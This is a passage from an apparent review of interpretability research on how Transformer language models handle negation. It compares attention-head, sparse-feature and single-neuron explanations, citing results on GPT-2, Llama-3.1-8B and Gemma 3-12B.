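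In a Transformer, "not" can affect a distant word because attention heads copy information from one position to another. A 2021 review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, cites evidence that several heads in BERT link the words in the scope of a negation to its cue, even before fine-tuning for that task. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 pairs of sentences and attributed negation in GPT-2 Small mainly to a few heads in layers 4 to 6. Their evidence is weak because switching off these heads lowered their measure of sensitivity to negation on their own sentences but slightly raised it on an outside test set.

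*How Language Models Process Negation* traces negation in more detail in larger models, using prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B, information about "not" reaches the position of the negated word by about layer 4. Attention heads around layer 14 then carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

The paper tests whether these heads build a representation of "not Y", which would promote "solid" for "not gas", or only suppress Y. For each example, a language model checked the ten words that each of nine layers promoted most. In more than 80% of the examples, at least one of these words was related to "not Y". Suppressed words related to Y appeared in just over 30%. The standard is lenient because each example has 90 chances to match, and it favours the first explanation because many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in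 Asia".

Yoon and colleagues studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and reached a different conclusion. In Gemma 3-12B, some heads retrieve less of the original answer, and others promote the general category, such as cities. Certain neurons then promote particular members of the category, which are similar whatever the original answer was. On this account, the model does not work out which answer to exclude, so it fails when the original answer is suppressed too weakly. The different tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because "not an amphibian" leaves a few natural classes of animal, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost every city.

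Some attention heads also make models worse at handling negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* reports that cutting off attention in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%.

### The case for single neurons

Sparse features leave part of the model's activity unexplained, and one concept may be split among several of them. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), only 25% of the 512 most active features tested encoded sentiment, but that is still about 128 features for one concept. Some of the others were misleading. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) found that removing the same feature in many contexts rarely had a consistent effect on the output.

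In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring a layer's output after it had mixed its neurons together. They instead measured each neuron directly after the non-linear function, which acts on each neuron separately. This change alone made the group of neurons needed about 100 times smaller.

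The researchers tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They kept the neurons with the highest attribution and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and it took a similar number of sparse features to do the same. To get the number of neurons this low, they also had to replace integrated gradients, the method behind conductance, with a newer attribution method, so how concentrated a behaviour appears depends partly on the method used to measure it.

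Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without choosing a task in advance. They linked neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions in ten million texts, then tested the resulting groups on new texts. One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. When they removed this group, most predictions changed substantially. When they kept only this group and four neurons that are almost always active, out of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, the predictions stayed largely the same.

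Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, because they are redundant. Switching off one unit at a time would therefore have made all six look unimportant, and the same could happen with convolutional filters. Such small groups account for only part of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new texts, and of at least twelve layers for 3.3%.

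None of the 13 representative behaviours that they list involves negation. The count by Yoon and colleagues suggests that negation is spread over more neurons than the choice of a word after "an". In Gemma 3-12B, the top 1% of the neurons they examined, or 3,533 neurons, account for 39.7% of the total positive attribution for the change of answer. Restoring these neurons to their values without the negation shifted the model's preferences more than restoring random neurons did, so the effect is concentrated, though in thousands of neurons.
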